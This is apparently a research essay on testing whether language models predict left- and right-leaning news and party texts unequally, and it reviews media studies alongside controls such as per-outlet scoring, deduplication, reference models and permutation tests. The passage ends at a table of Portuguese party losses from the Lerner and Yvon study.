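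In *Liberals Possess More National Consensus on Political Attitudes in the United States*, Ondish and Stern (2018) used two large sets of survey data spanning four decades. Liberals consistently agreed with one another on political issues more than conservatives did, according to Pacific Standard's *Liberals Aren’t as Divided as They Think*. This challenges the idea that the right is more coherent, but it doesn't directly contradict the findings on parties, because many Democrats aren't liberals. Ondish and Stern also cite research suggesting that conservatives have more like-minded social circles, so a conservative might hear more agreement from friends even though conservatives across the country disagree more.

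These surveys measure what voters think, but journalists wrote the test articles. If voters' agreement did affect news prose, Abramowitz's results would imply that left articles became easier to predict relative to right ones between 2012 and 2020. The claim that Republicans are more unified fits the early 2010s better than the end of the corpus, and in any year it depends on whether unity means sharing a label or sharing positions.

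### The structure of right-wing media

The second book, *Network Propaganda* (Benkler, Faris and Roberts, 2018), is closer to the test because it studies news outlets. It analysed just under four million political stories from more than 40,000 online sources, covering spring 2015 to January 2018. One set of maps placed two outlets close together if many of their stories linked to each other, and another did so if the same Twitter accounts shared stories from both on the same day.

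For the 2016 election, both kinds of map showed a right-wing cluster separated from everything else. Left and centre outlets overlapped around The Washington Post, The New York Times, CNN and Politico. Breitbart and Fox News were the hubs of the right, which had almost no overlap with the centre. People on the left often read and shared mainstream newspapers, while on the right the most partisan outlets received the most attention. Removing suspected automated accounts from the Twitter data did not meaningfully change these results.

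The three right outlets in the 2022 corpus, Fox News, Breitbart and The Washington Times, all belong to the right-wing cluster, so they may plausibly pass stories and arguments to one another. But the same maps place the corpus's three largest mainstream left outlets, The Washington Post, The New York Times and CNN, near two of its centre outlets, USA Today and The Hill. If an outlet's position on the map determined how predictable it was, those five should have similar scores. Liu and colleagues found the left harder to predict than the centre, but HuffPost and Daily Kos, which supply 44% of the left's articles, might have raised the left's average pseudo-perplexity.

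The maps also show that outlets can be close without agreeing. During the Republican primaries, Breitbart repeatedly attacked Fox News as weak on immigration and hostile to Donald Trump, calling it "The Anti-Trump Network" in one widely shared headline. On the Twitter map, Fox News drifted away from Breitbart's cluster in early 2016 and recovered only in April and May. On the link map, the two remained the main poles of conservative media throughout the election. A story attacking Fox News can link to it just as a story praising it can. The smaller group of outlets around *National Review* was distinct from both.

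Grossmann and Hopkins might not see such fights as a problem for their thesis. They explain the rise of the Tea Party, a conservative movement within the Republican Party, as an expected result of the party's concern with doctrinal purity. But when conservatives argue over who is conservative enough, right-leaning outlets have more opposing positions to report, so a shared ideology can make their message less coherent.

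Hagar, Wachs and Horvát (2021), in *Publishing patterns reflect political polarization in news media*, looked for resemblance between outlets in the contributors they shared. They traced 368 contributors to 13 outlets through 6,032 articles from June 2014 to July 2017. They counted two outlets as connected if they shared more contributors than expected from 10,000 randomly rearranged networks. The four right-leaning outlets had five of the six possible connections. The nine left and centre outlets formed a loose chain, in which only three had more than two connections.

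Shared writers are a good reason to expect shared habits, and they are the most direct evidence that right-leaning outlets resemble one another. But they probably have only a small effect on a perplexity test. The 6,032 articles are under 5% of the 131,860 in the original collection, and their contributors include activists, politicians and academics as well as journalists, whereas most articles in the 2022 corpus presumably come from staff reporters and news agencies. Some of the four right-leaning outlets are also missing from the corpus.

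It is less clear how long this structure has existed. A chapter in *The Disinformation Age* (2020) argues that the asymmetry grew out of political economy more than technology, through the interaction of political culture, regulation and communications. If so, the asymmetry could be older than the 2015 maps.

### Rhetoric on television

In the largest recent study of partisan language in the news, *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) analysed 408,464 episodes broadcast by six US stations between January 2013 and March 2025. They had GPT-4o rate a sample of segments from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative), then trained a smaller model on those ratings to score all 3.5 million segments. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with human ratings, and four other language models with different political leanings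 gave the same main results.

More than 90% of Fox News episodes were clearly partisan, compared with about 55% at MSNBC and 30% at CNN. The stations also differed in how they expressed their slant:

| Share of segments | Fox News | MSNBC | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing the station's own side | 69.8% | 39.3% | 22.7% |
| Negative about the other side | 61.6% | 52.5% | 35.0% |
| Inflammatory language | 33.6% | 18.1% | 10.5% |
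| Focus on factual reporting | 16.6% | 32.9% | 49.4% |

Fox News supported its own side more often than it criticised the other on every topic except climate change. MSNBC and CNN shifted emphasis with the topic and the party in power. For example, they mostly attacked Republicans on elections and immigration but mostly promoted Democratic views on climate change. The odds of combining praise for one party with attacks on the other were about three times as high for Fox News as for MSNBC.

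This is good evidence that Fox News is more consistent in its rhetoric, but not much evidence about its wording. Based on the shares in the table, the uncertainty about whether a segment supports the station's own side is 0.88 bits for Fox News and 0.97 bits for MSNBC. Greater consistency therefore reduces uncertainty by less than 0.1 bits over a whole segment. Dutta and colleagues tracked eight such yes-or-no features, and knowing all of them would remove at most 8 bits. Any larger effect on perplexity would have to come from the wording of the sentences, which the study did not measure. For example, hosts might praise Republicans in the same phrases every night.

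It also has only one conservative station, so it can't show whether conservative outlets resemble one another. Even within Fox News, scores varied widely, averaging 84.6 for Sean Hannity's programme and 68.1 for Bret Baier's. The two MSNBC programmes were closer together, averaging 30.5 for Rachel Maddow's and 40.0 for *Morning Joe*.

### Style in written news

Hagar and colleagues also compared the writing in their two clusters of articles. They counted words in categories such as emotion, certainty and the past tense, and found significant differences in 50 of 85 features. Right-leaning articles used more emotional words (5.10 per 100 words, compared with 4.33), more negative ones (2.36 and 1.88) and more words expressing certainty, such as "always" and "never" (1.30 and 1.06). The left and centre articles used more past-tense verbs and more words for hearing and perceiving.

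These differences could raise or lower perplexity. Common words such as "always" may be easy to guess, while a colourful insult may not be. The differences are also small. Even if each of the 0.77 extra emotional words per 100 changed the loss by a full unit in natural logarithms, the average loss would change by less than 0.01 and pseudo-perplexity by less than 1%.

Right-leaning articles were also more often about conservatism and liberalism, leading Democrats and Republican politics, while left and centre articles were more often about science, the media and health care. A narrower focus on party politics could make the right-leaning articles more repetitive. The 2022 study's filter for political articles would have removed some of this difference in topics.

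Headlines show a stronger contrast. In *Computational Assessment of Hyperpartisanship in News Titles*, Lyu, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a BERT classifier on 2,200 hand-labelled titles and ran it on 1.8 million titles from nine outlets between 2014 and 2022. They counted a title as hyperpartisan if it expressed an aggressive, one-sided opinion or described a conflict between political opponents. The classifier was correct on 84% of a separate set of labelled titles. It labelled 31.65% of titles from right-leaning outlets hyperpartisan, compared with 14.20% from left-leaning outlets and 8.91% from centrist ones. The pattern remained when they looked only at political news.

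These figures are evidence of slant rather than predictability, because a hyperpartisan title can be clichéd or surprising. Lyu and colleagues used 95 features of word choice to measure the linguistic distance between the left, centre and right groups, but they did not compare the outlets within each group. One result complicates the idea of a distinctive right-wing language. Around the 2016 election, left and right titles about the political system were usually more similar to each other than either was to centre titles.

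Emotional language does not consistently set the right apart either. In *Tracing Partisan Bias to Its Emotional Fingerprints*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) compared left, centre and right articles on the same stories from an AllSides collection, scoring words for how pleasant, intense and commanding they were. On intense negative language, the left scored 2.56, the right 2.44 and the centre 2.41. For overall emotional intensity, the only significant difference between two groups was that the left scored higher than the centre.

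This seems to conflict with Hagar and colleagues' finding that the right uses more negative words. The difference may arise because they grouped left and centre outlets together, so plain writing in the centre could hide emotional writing on the left. They also did not match articles by story, and a side that writes more about its opponents may use more negative words for that reason.

Of these four studies, the study by Liu, Luo and colleagues has the ordering closest to the 2022 perplexity result, with the centre and right close together and the left further away. If emotional language is harder to predict, it could raise the left's perplexity even if the right isn't unusually unified. But the differences are only a few percent, and the researchers didn't test predictability.

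### The outlets and years of the 2022 corpus

The evidence covers the 2022 corpus unevenly, even before the question of what each study measured:

| Study | Period | Outlets also in the corpus | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benkler, Faris and Roberts | 2015–2018 | 10 of 11 | Links and sharing |
| Hagar and colleagues | 2014–2017 | 5 | Shared writers, topics and style |
| Lyu and colleagues | 2014–2022 | 3 | Hyperpartisan titles |
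| Dutta and colleagues | 2013–2025 | 2, on television | Rhetorical strategies |

None of these studies includes anything from before 2013, although the corpus starts in 2000. For the years they cover, they provide reasonable evidence that right-leaning outlets form a tighter group and that Fox News has a more consistent message. The evidence that right-leaning articles have lower entropy is much weaker. Agreement and similarity between articles can lower entropy by only a few bits per article unless they also make the prose more repetitive, and none of the studies measured how much text or vocabulary articles on the same side share.

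The centre also scores low, which is a further difficulty. In headlines and on television, the right is furthest from the centre's plain, factual style, so it probably scores low for a different reason. Repeated slogans could explain the right's score, but so could reprinted agency copy or the larger number of training articles per outlet.

Liu and colleagues could have looked for repetition more directly. To match articles on the same story, they had already calculated how much vocabulary pairs of articles from different outlets shared. Averaging those figures separately for left pairs and right pairs would have shown whether Fox News, Breitbart and The Washington Times described the same event in more similar words than the five left outlets did. Shared vocabulary isn't the same as low entropy, but a clear difference would have been the first evidence from the articles themselves for their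 explanation.

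## Controls that separate the explanations

The 2022 gap could mean that right-leaning text has lower entropy, that the models fitted it better, or both. A tester can narrow this down by removing other possible causes one at a time, starting with controls that only change how the scores are averaged and ending with one that requires training new models.

### Scores for each outlet

The easiest control is to report the average loss for each outlet separately, along with its number of articles. Suppose four left outlets and all three right outlets each average 1.50, while a fifth left outlet, Daily Kos, averages 1.75. Daily Kos alone then raises the left's average across outlets to 1.55, which makes the left as a whole look harder to predict than the right.

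Group averages have misled researchers in a similar debate about whether languages like Turkish, which build words from many separate parts, are harder to model than languages like English. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux, 2025) re-examined a study which had concluded that tokenisers split words at more natural places in the Turkish-like group. That group did score higher on average, but English had the second-highest score of all 22 languages, and five languages in the English-like group scored higher than Turkish.

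The next control gives each side the same number of outlets. With five outlets on the left and three on the right, the tester can calculate the gap for each of the ten possible sets of three left outlets. If the right scores lower in all ten, the result doesn't depend on one or two unusual left outlets. Adding two right outlets would be better than dropping two left ones, because comparing three outlets with three is statistically very weak.

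An imbalance in training remains even when the test articles are balanced. Random and POLITICS trained on far more articles per outlet from the right than from the left, and correcting that means repeating the continued pretraining with the same number of articles from each outlet. CNN has the fewest, 64,988, and taking that many from each of three outlets per side would give each side 194,964 articles, a quarter of its original total. Since a smaller corpus could itself change the gap, the tester should also train a model on a corpus of this reduced size with the original mix of outlets. If the gap appears with the original mix and disappears with the equal one, the number of articles per outlet was the cause.

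### Copies, length and date

Liu and colleagues removed near-copies only within each outlet, so the next step is to look for them across outlets. Checking each of the 30,000 test articles against all 2.3 million articles in the corpus would take about 70 billion comparisons. But most reprints appear within days of the original, so the search can be limited to articles published within three days of each test article, which cuts the number to roughly 60 million.

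The 2022 study's rule, which treats two texts as copies if they differ by less than 10%, would miss many reprints. If a newspaper prints only the first half of an Associated Press report, its version differs from the original by about 50%. A better rule might treat two articles as copies if long shared passages make up most of the shorter one, so that two reports quoting the same speech don't count. The tester can then remove the reprints from the left and right outlets and leave the original with the agency. This prevents agency text from lowering one side's score, except where a reporter has rewritten it.

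Length and date can be matched together by sorting the articles into cells and keeping the same number from each side in every cell:

| Year and length | Left articles | Right articles | Kept from each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, under 400 words | 300 | 700 | 300 |
| 2016, 400 words or more | 900 | 500 | 500 |
| 2020, under 400 words | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| 2020, 400 words or more | 600 | 400 | 400 |
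| Total | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,400 |

In this invented example, matching discards 30% of the articles. A real test would use narrower cells, perhaps one for each combination of month and 100-word length range. Lerner and Yvon matched party texts on length because longer texts scored lower per character. Matching still leaves differences in subject and genre, since a 300-word brief and a 300-word opinion column from the same month would fall in the same cell.

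To rule out memorised articles, the tester should use only articles published after the model's training data ends. Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) took a similar precaution in *CommunityLM*, which used language models to predict the results of a US opinion survey that began on 10 April 2020. They trained on tweets posted up to that date and compared the results with those of models whose training data ended earlier.

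Unmodified RoBERTa came out in 2019, so it can't have trained on anything from 2020 or later. If the 2022 corpus is spread evenly over time, it contains about 160,000 such articles, all usable for testing this model. For Random and POLITICS, the tester would have to collect articles published after June 2021. Even then, a new article may repeat background paragraphs from an old one. Recent articles also can't correct an imbalance in what the model learned, because a model trained on years of Fox News should still predict next month's Fox News well.

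### Articles on the same story

Comparing articles about the same events would control for the remaining differences in subject. Liu and colleagues had already grouped their articles by story for training, so a tester could subtract the average loss on right-leaning articles from the average loss on left-leaning ones within each group, then average the differences. Publishing more poll stories would give a side no advantage, because each would be compared only with other reports of the same poll.

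Research on whether some languages are harder to model than others uses a stricter version of this control. Training corpora in different languages vary in size and subject, and some subjects are harder to predict, so *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?* (Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues, 2018) used European Parliament debates, which exist in 21 languages. Each model was trained on the same statements in its own language, then tested on a separate set of statements that was also the same for every language.

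The researchers added up the bits a model needed for each statement and divided by the length of the English version. Dividing by each language's own character count would have favoured long spellings. The Czech "puč" and the German "Putsch" mean the same thing, but the German word is twice as long, so at equal probability it would need half as many bits per character. With the better of their two kinds of model, English needed 0.85 bits per English character and Hungarian 1.09. Languages with more word endings tended to need more bits, with a correlation of 0.59. When the researchers replaced every word with its dictionary form, the correlation disappeared.

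Translation removed the differences in content, but it couldn't separate entropy from divergence. Cotterell and colleagues acknowledged that the extra word endings might carry additional information or that the models might be bad at predicting them. A year later, *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues, 2019) revisited the question with models that were probably better tuned. Finnish became much easier to predict, and the correlation with word endings fell to about 0.1, which was not significant. Some of the earlier difference was therefore probably divergence. A political gap found with one old model could shrink in the same way, which is a good reason to test several models.

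Same-story news is a weaker control than translation because two newsrooms choose different facts, as Daily Kos and Breitbart did in covering Donald Trump's COVID-19 test. The models are therefore not predicting the same content, even if readers might call the choice of facts political. The articles also differ in length, so only the loss per token is comparable, whereas Cotterell and colleagues could compare the total loss for a whole statement.

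The same content can be easier or harder to predict depending on its wording. Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026), in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, compared about 2,000 samples of English news with four human German translations of each. For 47% of the samples, some translations had a lower loss than the English and others had a higher one, so which language looked easier to predict depended on the translation used.

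Most of this averaged out. Each of the four complete German sets had a lower average loss than the English, at 6.43 to 6.64 compared with 6.91. The researchers could reverse the result only by building a new set from the hardest German version of every sample, which averaged 7.23. An ordinary study wouldn't do that by accident. But a newsroom's style isn't random, so if its editors always prefer the less predictable wording, averaging over more articles won't remove the effect.

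Bible translations give a rough idea of how large such effects can be. Across 11 German versions, Mielke and colleagues found that the number of bits their models used to encode the text had a standard deviation of about 5%. In another collection, with four English translations of each sentence, the standard deviation was about 1% with the same kind of model. A perplexity gap of a few percent between two small groups of outlets could therefore reflect a difference in style.

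Many outlets also skip many stories. The groups in the 2022 corpus average 4.29 articles from 11 outlets, so a typical outlet is missing from more than half of them. Mielke and colleagues developed a statistical model for a similar problem, missing translations, which a tester could adapt to news:

$$y_{ij} = n_i \cdot e^{d_j} \cdot e^{\varepsilon_{ij}}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ would be the average loss on outlet $j$'s article about story $i$, $n_i$ the difficulty of the story, $d_j$ the difficulty of the outlet and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ the remaining variation. Suppose two outlets both have a loss of 1.2 on an easy story, but only one also covers a hard story, with a loss of 1.8. That outlet's average loss is 1.5, compared with 1.2 for the other. In the model, the hard story accounts for this difference, and the two outlets have the same difficulty.

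This works properly only if articles are missing at random, which Mielke and colleagues call a strong assumption even for translations. The assumption is less plausible for news, because outlets often skip stories for political reasons. The stories both sides cover may also be the ones they report most similarly, so the gap on shared stories could be smaller than the gap across their full output.

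### Political and ordinary words

Scoring political words separately from the rest can show which words produce the gap. If right-leaning articles score lower on words such as "the", "said" and "Tuesday" but not on political terms, newsroom style or genre is a more likely cause than shared political language.

An overall gap can also appear when neither kind of word is easier on one side. Suppose political words have a loss of 3.0 and ordinary words 1.4, whichever side wrote them. If political words make up 12% of the left's tokens and 8% of the right's, the average losses are

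$$0.12 \times 3.0 + 0.88 \times 1.4 = 1.592 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.08 \times 3.0 + 0.92 \times 1.4 = 1.528$$

Pseudo-perplexity can be 6% lower on right-leaning news only because those articles use fewer political words. The tester should therefore report each side's share of political words as well as the losses.

The choice of words to score matters because the two sides use different ones. Jiang and colleagues collected equal numbers of tweets from committed Democrats and Republicans. "Illegal immigrants" appeared 251 times in the Democratic tweets and 2,233 times in the Republican ones, while "White people" appeared 3,625 and 1,862 times. A list of mostly one side's favourite terms would mainly measure how well the model predicts that side's vocabulary. Taking equal numbers of terms from each side and fixing the list before scoring anything would be fairer. The surrounding article should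 stay in the model's input.

### Reference models

Reference models can estimate how predictable each side's text would be to a model with no imbalance in its training, which none of these controls measures. The tester trains one small model from scratch on left articles and another on an equal amount of right articles. The tester then scores new articles from both sides with these two models and with the model under test, here called the audited model.

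The table shows invented average losses in nats, the unit for losses in natural logarithms:

| Model | Left articles | Right articles | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left reference | 2.9 | 3.0 | |
| Right reference | 3.2 | 2.7 | |
| Each side's own reference | 2.9 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Audited model A | 2.6 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Audited model B | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.5 |

Each reference model had the same amount of text from its own side, yet the left model has a loss of 2.9 on left articles and the right model 2.7 on right articles. This suggests that the right is easier to predict by 0.2 nats. Audited model A has the same gap, so nothing is left for its training data to explain. Model B has a gap of 0.5, which leaves 0.3 unexplained:

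$$\text{unexplained gap} = (2.8 - 2.3) - (2.9 - 2.7) = 0.3$$

The audited models score lower than the references on both left and right articles because they are larger and trained on more text. That doesn't matter as long as the gap is the same for both. Model A scores 0.3 lower than the references on both, while model B scores 0.1 lower on left articles and 0.4 lower on right articles.

Scoring each model on the opposite side's articles checks whether the models can tell the two sides' language apart. On each side's articles, the opposite side's model has a loss 0.3 nats higher than that side's own model. Equal losses would have meant that the two sides' language was nearly the same or that the models had learned too little to tell them apart. *Vulgaris* (2020), a study of medieval Italian, describes a measure of the distance between two kinds of text that averages the perplexities from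 such crossed tests. For political news, it is better to subtract the own-side loss first, because otherwise text that is hard to predict will also look distant.

Researchers have used parts of this design before. *Open or Closed LLM for Lesser-Resourced Languages?* (2025) trained a separate small model on 1,000 text samples from each of several Greek datasets, then scored every dataset with every model. Models did best on new text from their own dataset, but one dataset was harder than the others even for its own model. Jiang and colleagues trained separate versions of GPT-2 on 4,759,441 tweets from each US party, discarding more than a third of the Democratic tweets to make the numbers equal. They used the models to predict which party's supporters felt more warmly towards each of 30 people and groups, but did not compare perplexities.

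Researchers who trained models on tweets tried both training from scratch and starting from the published GPT-2, and found that starting from GPT-2 worked better for their purpose. But a perplexity test needs models trained from scratch, because a published model has already been trained on its own mix of left and right text. The tester should also stop training before the models memorise their articles. In one check, after ten passes through the tweets, about two-thirds of the tweets generated by the fine-tuned models were copies from their training data.

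The 2022 corpus is large enough for this. Three left outlets (HuffPost, The Washington Post and The New York Times) and all three right outlets each have roughly 100 million words or more, so each side could have about 300 million words, divided equally among its outlets. The reference models must use the audited model's tokeniser and scoring method, so if the audited model is RoBERTa, they must be masked models too.

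### Whether both references are equally good

Subtracting a baseline from the loss is an established idea. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019) introduced it for training models on mixtures of topics, because plain loss makes a naturally difficult topic look badly learned. *AutoMixAlign* (2025) calls the difference between a model's loss and the lowest achievable loss its "room for improvement". But according to *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), that minimum cannot be calculated from a corpus alone, and estimating it would require asking people how predictable the words are.

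A reference model only approximates the minimum, because its loss includes its own divergence. The entropy cancels in the subtraction, but this divergence does not:

$$\text{unexplained gap} = \left(D^{\text{audited}}_{\text{left}} - D^{\text{audited}}_{\text{right}}\right) - \left(D^{\text{reference}}_{\text{left}} - D^{\text{reference}}_{\text{right}}\right)$$

where $D$ is a model's divergence on one side's articles, and each side's reference is the model trained on that side. The result equals the audited model's difference in divergence only if both references are equally good, meaning that the second bracket is zero.

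This assumption could easily fail. In the table, model A's losses on new articles are 2.6 and 2.4, so the references are at least 0.3 nats above the minimum on both sides, and one could easily be closer to its minimum than the other. If right-leaning writers repeat themselves more, a small model will learn their language faster from the same amount of text. The 0.2 difference between the references might then be 0.1 of entropy and 0.1 of faster learning. In that case, 0.1 of model A's 0.2 gap would come from a better fit to the right, even though the calculation shows no unexplained gap.

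Training the references on increasing amounts of text can test the assumption. Divergence falls as a model gets more data, while the entropy of the text stays the same. If the difference between the references is 0.30 nats with 75 million words per side, 0.24 with 150 million and 0.20 with 300 million, part of it comes from divergence and would probably shrink further with more text. If it stays at 0.20 throughout, lower entropy on the right is the better explanation.

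An unexplained gap doesn't prove that the audited model trained on more text from one side. A large model can use patterns that small reference models miss, such as the repetition of a name introduced many paragraphs earlier, and one side's articles may contain more of these patterns. Repeating the calculation with larger reference models would show whether the gap remains.

Mielke and colleagues give the best example of balanced training changing a conclusion. Linguists had long suspected that translated text is easier to predict than text originally written in the same language. In the parliamentary debates, original sentences seemed to need about 2.7% more bits, but the models had trained mostly on translations. When the researchers trained new models on equal parts of original and translated text, the difference was −0.4%, plus or minus about 2 percentage points. They used one balanced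 model per language instead of two references, an approach that would also take fewer resources for political news. It would show whether a gap remains after balanced training, but not how much the two sides' language differs.

### The outlet as the unit of analysis

With thousands of articles, almost any gap will be statistically significant if the test treats each article as independent. Take these invented average losses:

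| Left outlet | Loss | Right outlet | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily Kos | 1.62 | Breitbart | 1.53 |
| CNN | 1.58 | The Washington Times | 1.51 |
| The New York Times | 1.56 | Fox News | 1.49 |
| The Washington Post | 1.55 | | |
| HuffPost | 1.50 | | |

The left outlets average 1.562 and the right ones 1.510, a gap of 0.052. With 10,000 articles per side and a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of the gap is about 0.006, which puts the gap roughly nine standard errors from zero. This is strong evidence that other articles from the same eight outlets would show the same gap, but not that left and right outlets differ in general, because any two groups of newsrooms will differ somewhat.

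A permutation test addresses the question about sides by using each outlet's average as a single observation. If the labels had nothing to do with predictability, any three of the eight outlets would be equally likely to carry the label "right". There are

$$\binom{8}{3} = \frac{8!}{3!\,5!} = 56$$

ways to assign the labels. The tester calculates the gap for all 56 and counts how many are at least as large as the real one. In the example, three are: the real labels and the two that put HuffPost on the right in place of Breitbart or The Washington Times. The p-value is 3/56, or 0.054, so the gap just misses the usual threshold of 0.05.

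Even if every right outlet scored lower than every left one, the p-value would be 1/56, or about 0.018. Scoring more articles from the same outlets would not lower it. This p-value assumes the tester predicted beforehand that right outlets would score lower. In a two-sided test on the outlets' ranks, the p-value can't go below 2/56, or about 0.036.

More outlets help much more than more articles:

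| Left outlets | Right outlets | Possible labellings | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 3 | 56 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 5 | 252 | 0.004 |
| 8 | 8 | 12,870 | 0.0001 |

The 2022 study had three centre outlets and three right outlets, so a comparison between the two groups can't produce a p-value below 0.05. The same limit applies to any comparison that drops two left outlets to make the group sizes equal.

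A low p-value doesn't show what caused the difference in losses. If the training data included more articles from right-leaning outlets, those outlets would tend to have lower losses even if politics had no effect. The test is also less reliable when outlets share writers or reprint one another's articles, because the outlets are then not independent observations.

### Reporting and interpreting the result

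A report of the test should include:

- The model, the end date of its training data and any continued pretraining.
- The outlets, the source and date of their labels, and the number of test articles from each.
- The scoring method, including the treatment of long articles and words split into several tokens.
- The average loss for each outlet, and the gap both with equal weight per outlet and with equal weight per article.
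- The gap before and after removing copies, matching length and date, and restricting the test to recent articles or shared stories.
- The losses on political and ordinary words, with each side's share of political words.
- The losses of both reference models on both sides, for several amounts of training text.
- The p-value from relabelling outlets, with the smallest value possible.

| Pattern of results | Permitted conclusion |
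|---|---|
| The gap disappears without one outlet | It describes that outlet and not its side |
| The gap disappears after removing copies or matching length and date | The choice of test articles produced it |
| The gap appears only in articles from before the end of the training data | The model may have memorised more of one side's articles, or the events of those years may matter |
| The gap disappears within shared stories | The sides' choice of subjects probably produced it |
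| The gap appears only in ordinary words | Style or genre is more likely than political language |
| The audited model and the references have the same gap | One side's text is easier to predict or to learn, and there is no sign of an imbalance in the audited model |
| The audited model has a gap and the references have none | The audited model fits one side better, most likely because of its training data |
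| The audited model has a larger gap than the references | Both explanations probably contribute |
| The gap is clear across articles but not across relabelled outlets | It holds for these outlets but may not hold for left and right media in general |

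## The same test on current models and party texts

Lerner and Yvon published the closest successor to the 2022 test in June 2026. They scored politicians' words instead of news articles, and found that the words of social-democratic parties were easier to predict than those of nationalist parties. At first sight, this reverses the 2022 result, in which right-leaning news was easier to predict than left-leaning news.

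They tested five base models: Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion, and Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion. They also tested the instruction-tuned version of each. All ten are left-to-right models, so the researchers could use ordinary perplexity and didn't need to mask anything. The texts came from three collections, which cover 37 languages between them:

| Collection | Content | Period tested | Languages |
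|---|---|---|---|
| Manifesto | Party programmes, split into sentences | 2018 onwards | 29 |
| ParlaMint | Debates in national parliaments | 2022 onwards | 26 |
| 21-EuroParl | European Parliament speeches and their translations | 2011 | 21 |

Each text is labeled with the party of its author or speaker, so the researchers did not have to rely on anyone's rating of an outlet.

### Equal probability as a standard of fairness

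Lerner and Yvon count a model as fair if it gives every party's texts the same perplexity. But one party's texts may have higher entropy than another's. Suppose one party's politicians choose among 1,000 equally likely sentences and another's among 100. A perfect model of both gives each of the first party's sentences a probability of 0.1% and each of the second's 1%, so it fails the test. To pass, it would have to become worse at predicting the second party's sentences.

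Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026), in *Equalized Generative Treatment*, avoid this problem by proposing that a model is fair if its divergence from each group's own material is about the same. The perfect model in the example passes, because both divergences are zero. They also show that a model can produce each group's material in exactly the right proportions and still fail this test. In one of their examples, such a model has a divergence of 0.02 for one group and 1.98 for the other.

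Nobody knows the true distribution of a party's speeches, so a researcher would have to estimate the divergence. Vérine and colleagues measure what share of a model's generated samples resemble real ones, and what share of the real samples the generated ones cover. When small Llama and Gemma models generated biographies, both measures differed considerably between biographies of men and those of women. A similar comparison of real and generated manifestos would be a useful addition to the perplexity test.

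One can still argue that perplexity should be equal across parties. Someone who uses a model to translate a party's speeches cares how well it handles them, whether the difficulty comes from the model's training or from the speeches themselves. On this view, unequal perplexity is a sign that the model may work less well on some parties' texts.

### Matching the lengths of texts

Lerner and Yvon found that longer texts needed fewer bits per character with every model and in every language. Because parties' texts differ greatly in length, this would have distorted the comparison.

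They therefore gave all the parties in a language the same mix of lengths. They sorted the texts into 100 length ranges and found the smallest number that any party had in each range. These minimums set the target mix, and each party kept as many texts as it could without departing from it. Here is an invented example with only two ranges:

| Party | Short texts | Long texts | Short texts kept | Long texts kept |
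|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| B | 150 | 300 | 150 | 100 |
| C | 600 | 500 | 600 | 400 |

All three parties end up with 60% short texts and 40% long ones, and party C can keep more of both. The researchers left out parties with fewer than 100 texts. They describe this matching only for the manifestos and national debates, so length may still affect their European Parliament results.

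### Whether the parties differ

For each language, Lerner and Yvon used a Kruskal–Wallis test to check whether the parties' scores differed by more than chance. The test ranks all the texts from easiest to hardest to predict, then measures how far each party's average rank is from the middle:

$$H = \frac{12}{N(N+1)}\sum_j n_j\left(\bar{R}_j - \frac{N+1}{2}\right)^2$$

Here $N$ is the total number of texts, $n_j$ the number from party $j$ and $\bar{R}_j$ their average rank. If the parties' texts are evenly mixed through the ranking, $H$ is close to zero. For most languages and models, $H$ was large enough to give a p-value below 0.01. The languages where the p-value was often higher had little data. Icelandic and Ukrainian, for example, had only 63 manifesto texts per party.

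With plenty of text, the test can detect differences too small to matter. Given 1,000 texts from each of two parties, the p-value falls below 0.01 if one party's text is harder to predict in 53.5% of random pairs. The test also treats sentences from the same manifesto as independent, as it does articles from the same outlet. The result is therefore better evidence about these particular texts than about how the parties write in general.

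### Results by party family

The Kruskal–Wallis test doesn't show which parties have high scores, and scores in different languages, such as Danish and Hebrew, are not directly comparable. To combine results across languages, Lerner and Yvon sorted national parties into five families and ranked the families within each of ten languages by how hard their manifestos were to predict. The hardest family got 0 points, the next 1, and so on up to 4 for the easiest. A family's final score, called a Borda count, is its average over the ten languages. A score of 2.0 means the family ranks in the middle on average.

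| Party family | Llama 3.1 70B, base | Range across the five base models |
|---|---|---|
| Socialist and other left | 2.1 | 1.8–2.2 |
| Social democratic | 3.3 | 3.0–3.3 |
| Liberal | 1.8 | 1.6–1.9 |
| Conservative | 2.4 | 2.4–2.6 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.4 | 0.4–0.7 |

Lerner and Yvon write that, with the largest Llama model, social democrats were almost always first and nationalists almost always last. The scores support the claim about nationalists more strongly. Assuming no ties, the nationalists' score of 0.4 means 4 points from ten languages, so they were last in at least six. The social democrats' score of 3.3 means 33 points out of 40, which they could have reached with anywhere from three to eight first places.

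Conservatives did better than both liberals and the parties to the left of the social democrats, so scores do not change steadily from left to right. Ranks also don't show how large the differences are, since a family that was 1% harder to predict than all the others in every language would score 0. A score of 2.0 does not guarantee equal treatment, because a family that came first in five languages and last in the other five would also get it.

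### A check on the Portuguese results

Portuguese is the only language for which Lerner and Yvon publish the manifesto and debate scores of individual parties. They report that the radical-left Left Bloc and the far-right Chega had the highest losses in both collections, and the centre-left Socialist Party the lowest. Their own figures support only part of this. The table gives the average loss in bits per text for the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, with the seats each party won in the 2022 election:

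| Party | Seats | Debates | Manifestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist Party | 120 | 521 | 117 |
| Social Democratic Party (centre-right) | 77 | 556 | 126 |
| Chega | 12 | 592 | 141 |
| Liberal Initiative | 8 | 579 | 127 |
| Communist Party | 6 | 539 | 120 |
| Left Bloc | 5 | 574 | 125 |
| Livre (green left) | 1 | 598 | 122 |
| People–Animals–Nature | 1 | 570 | 113 |
| CDS – People's Party (conservative) | 0 | 596 | 124 |

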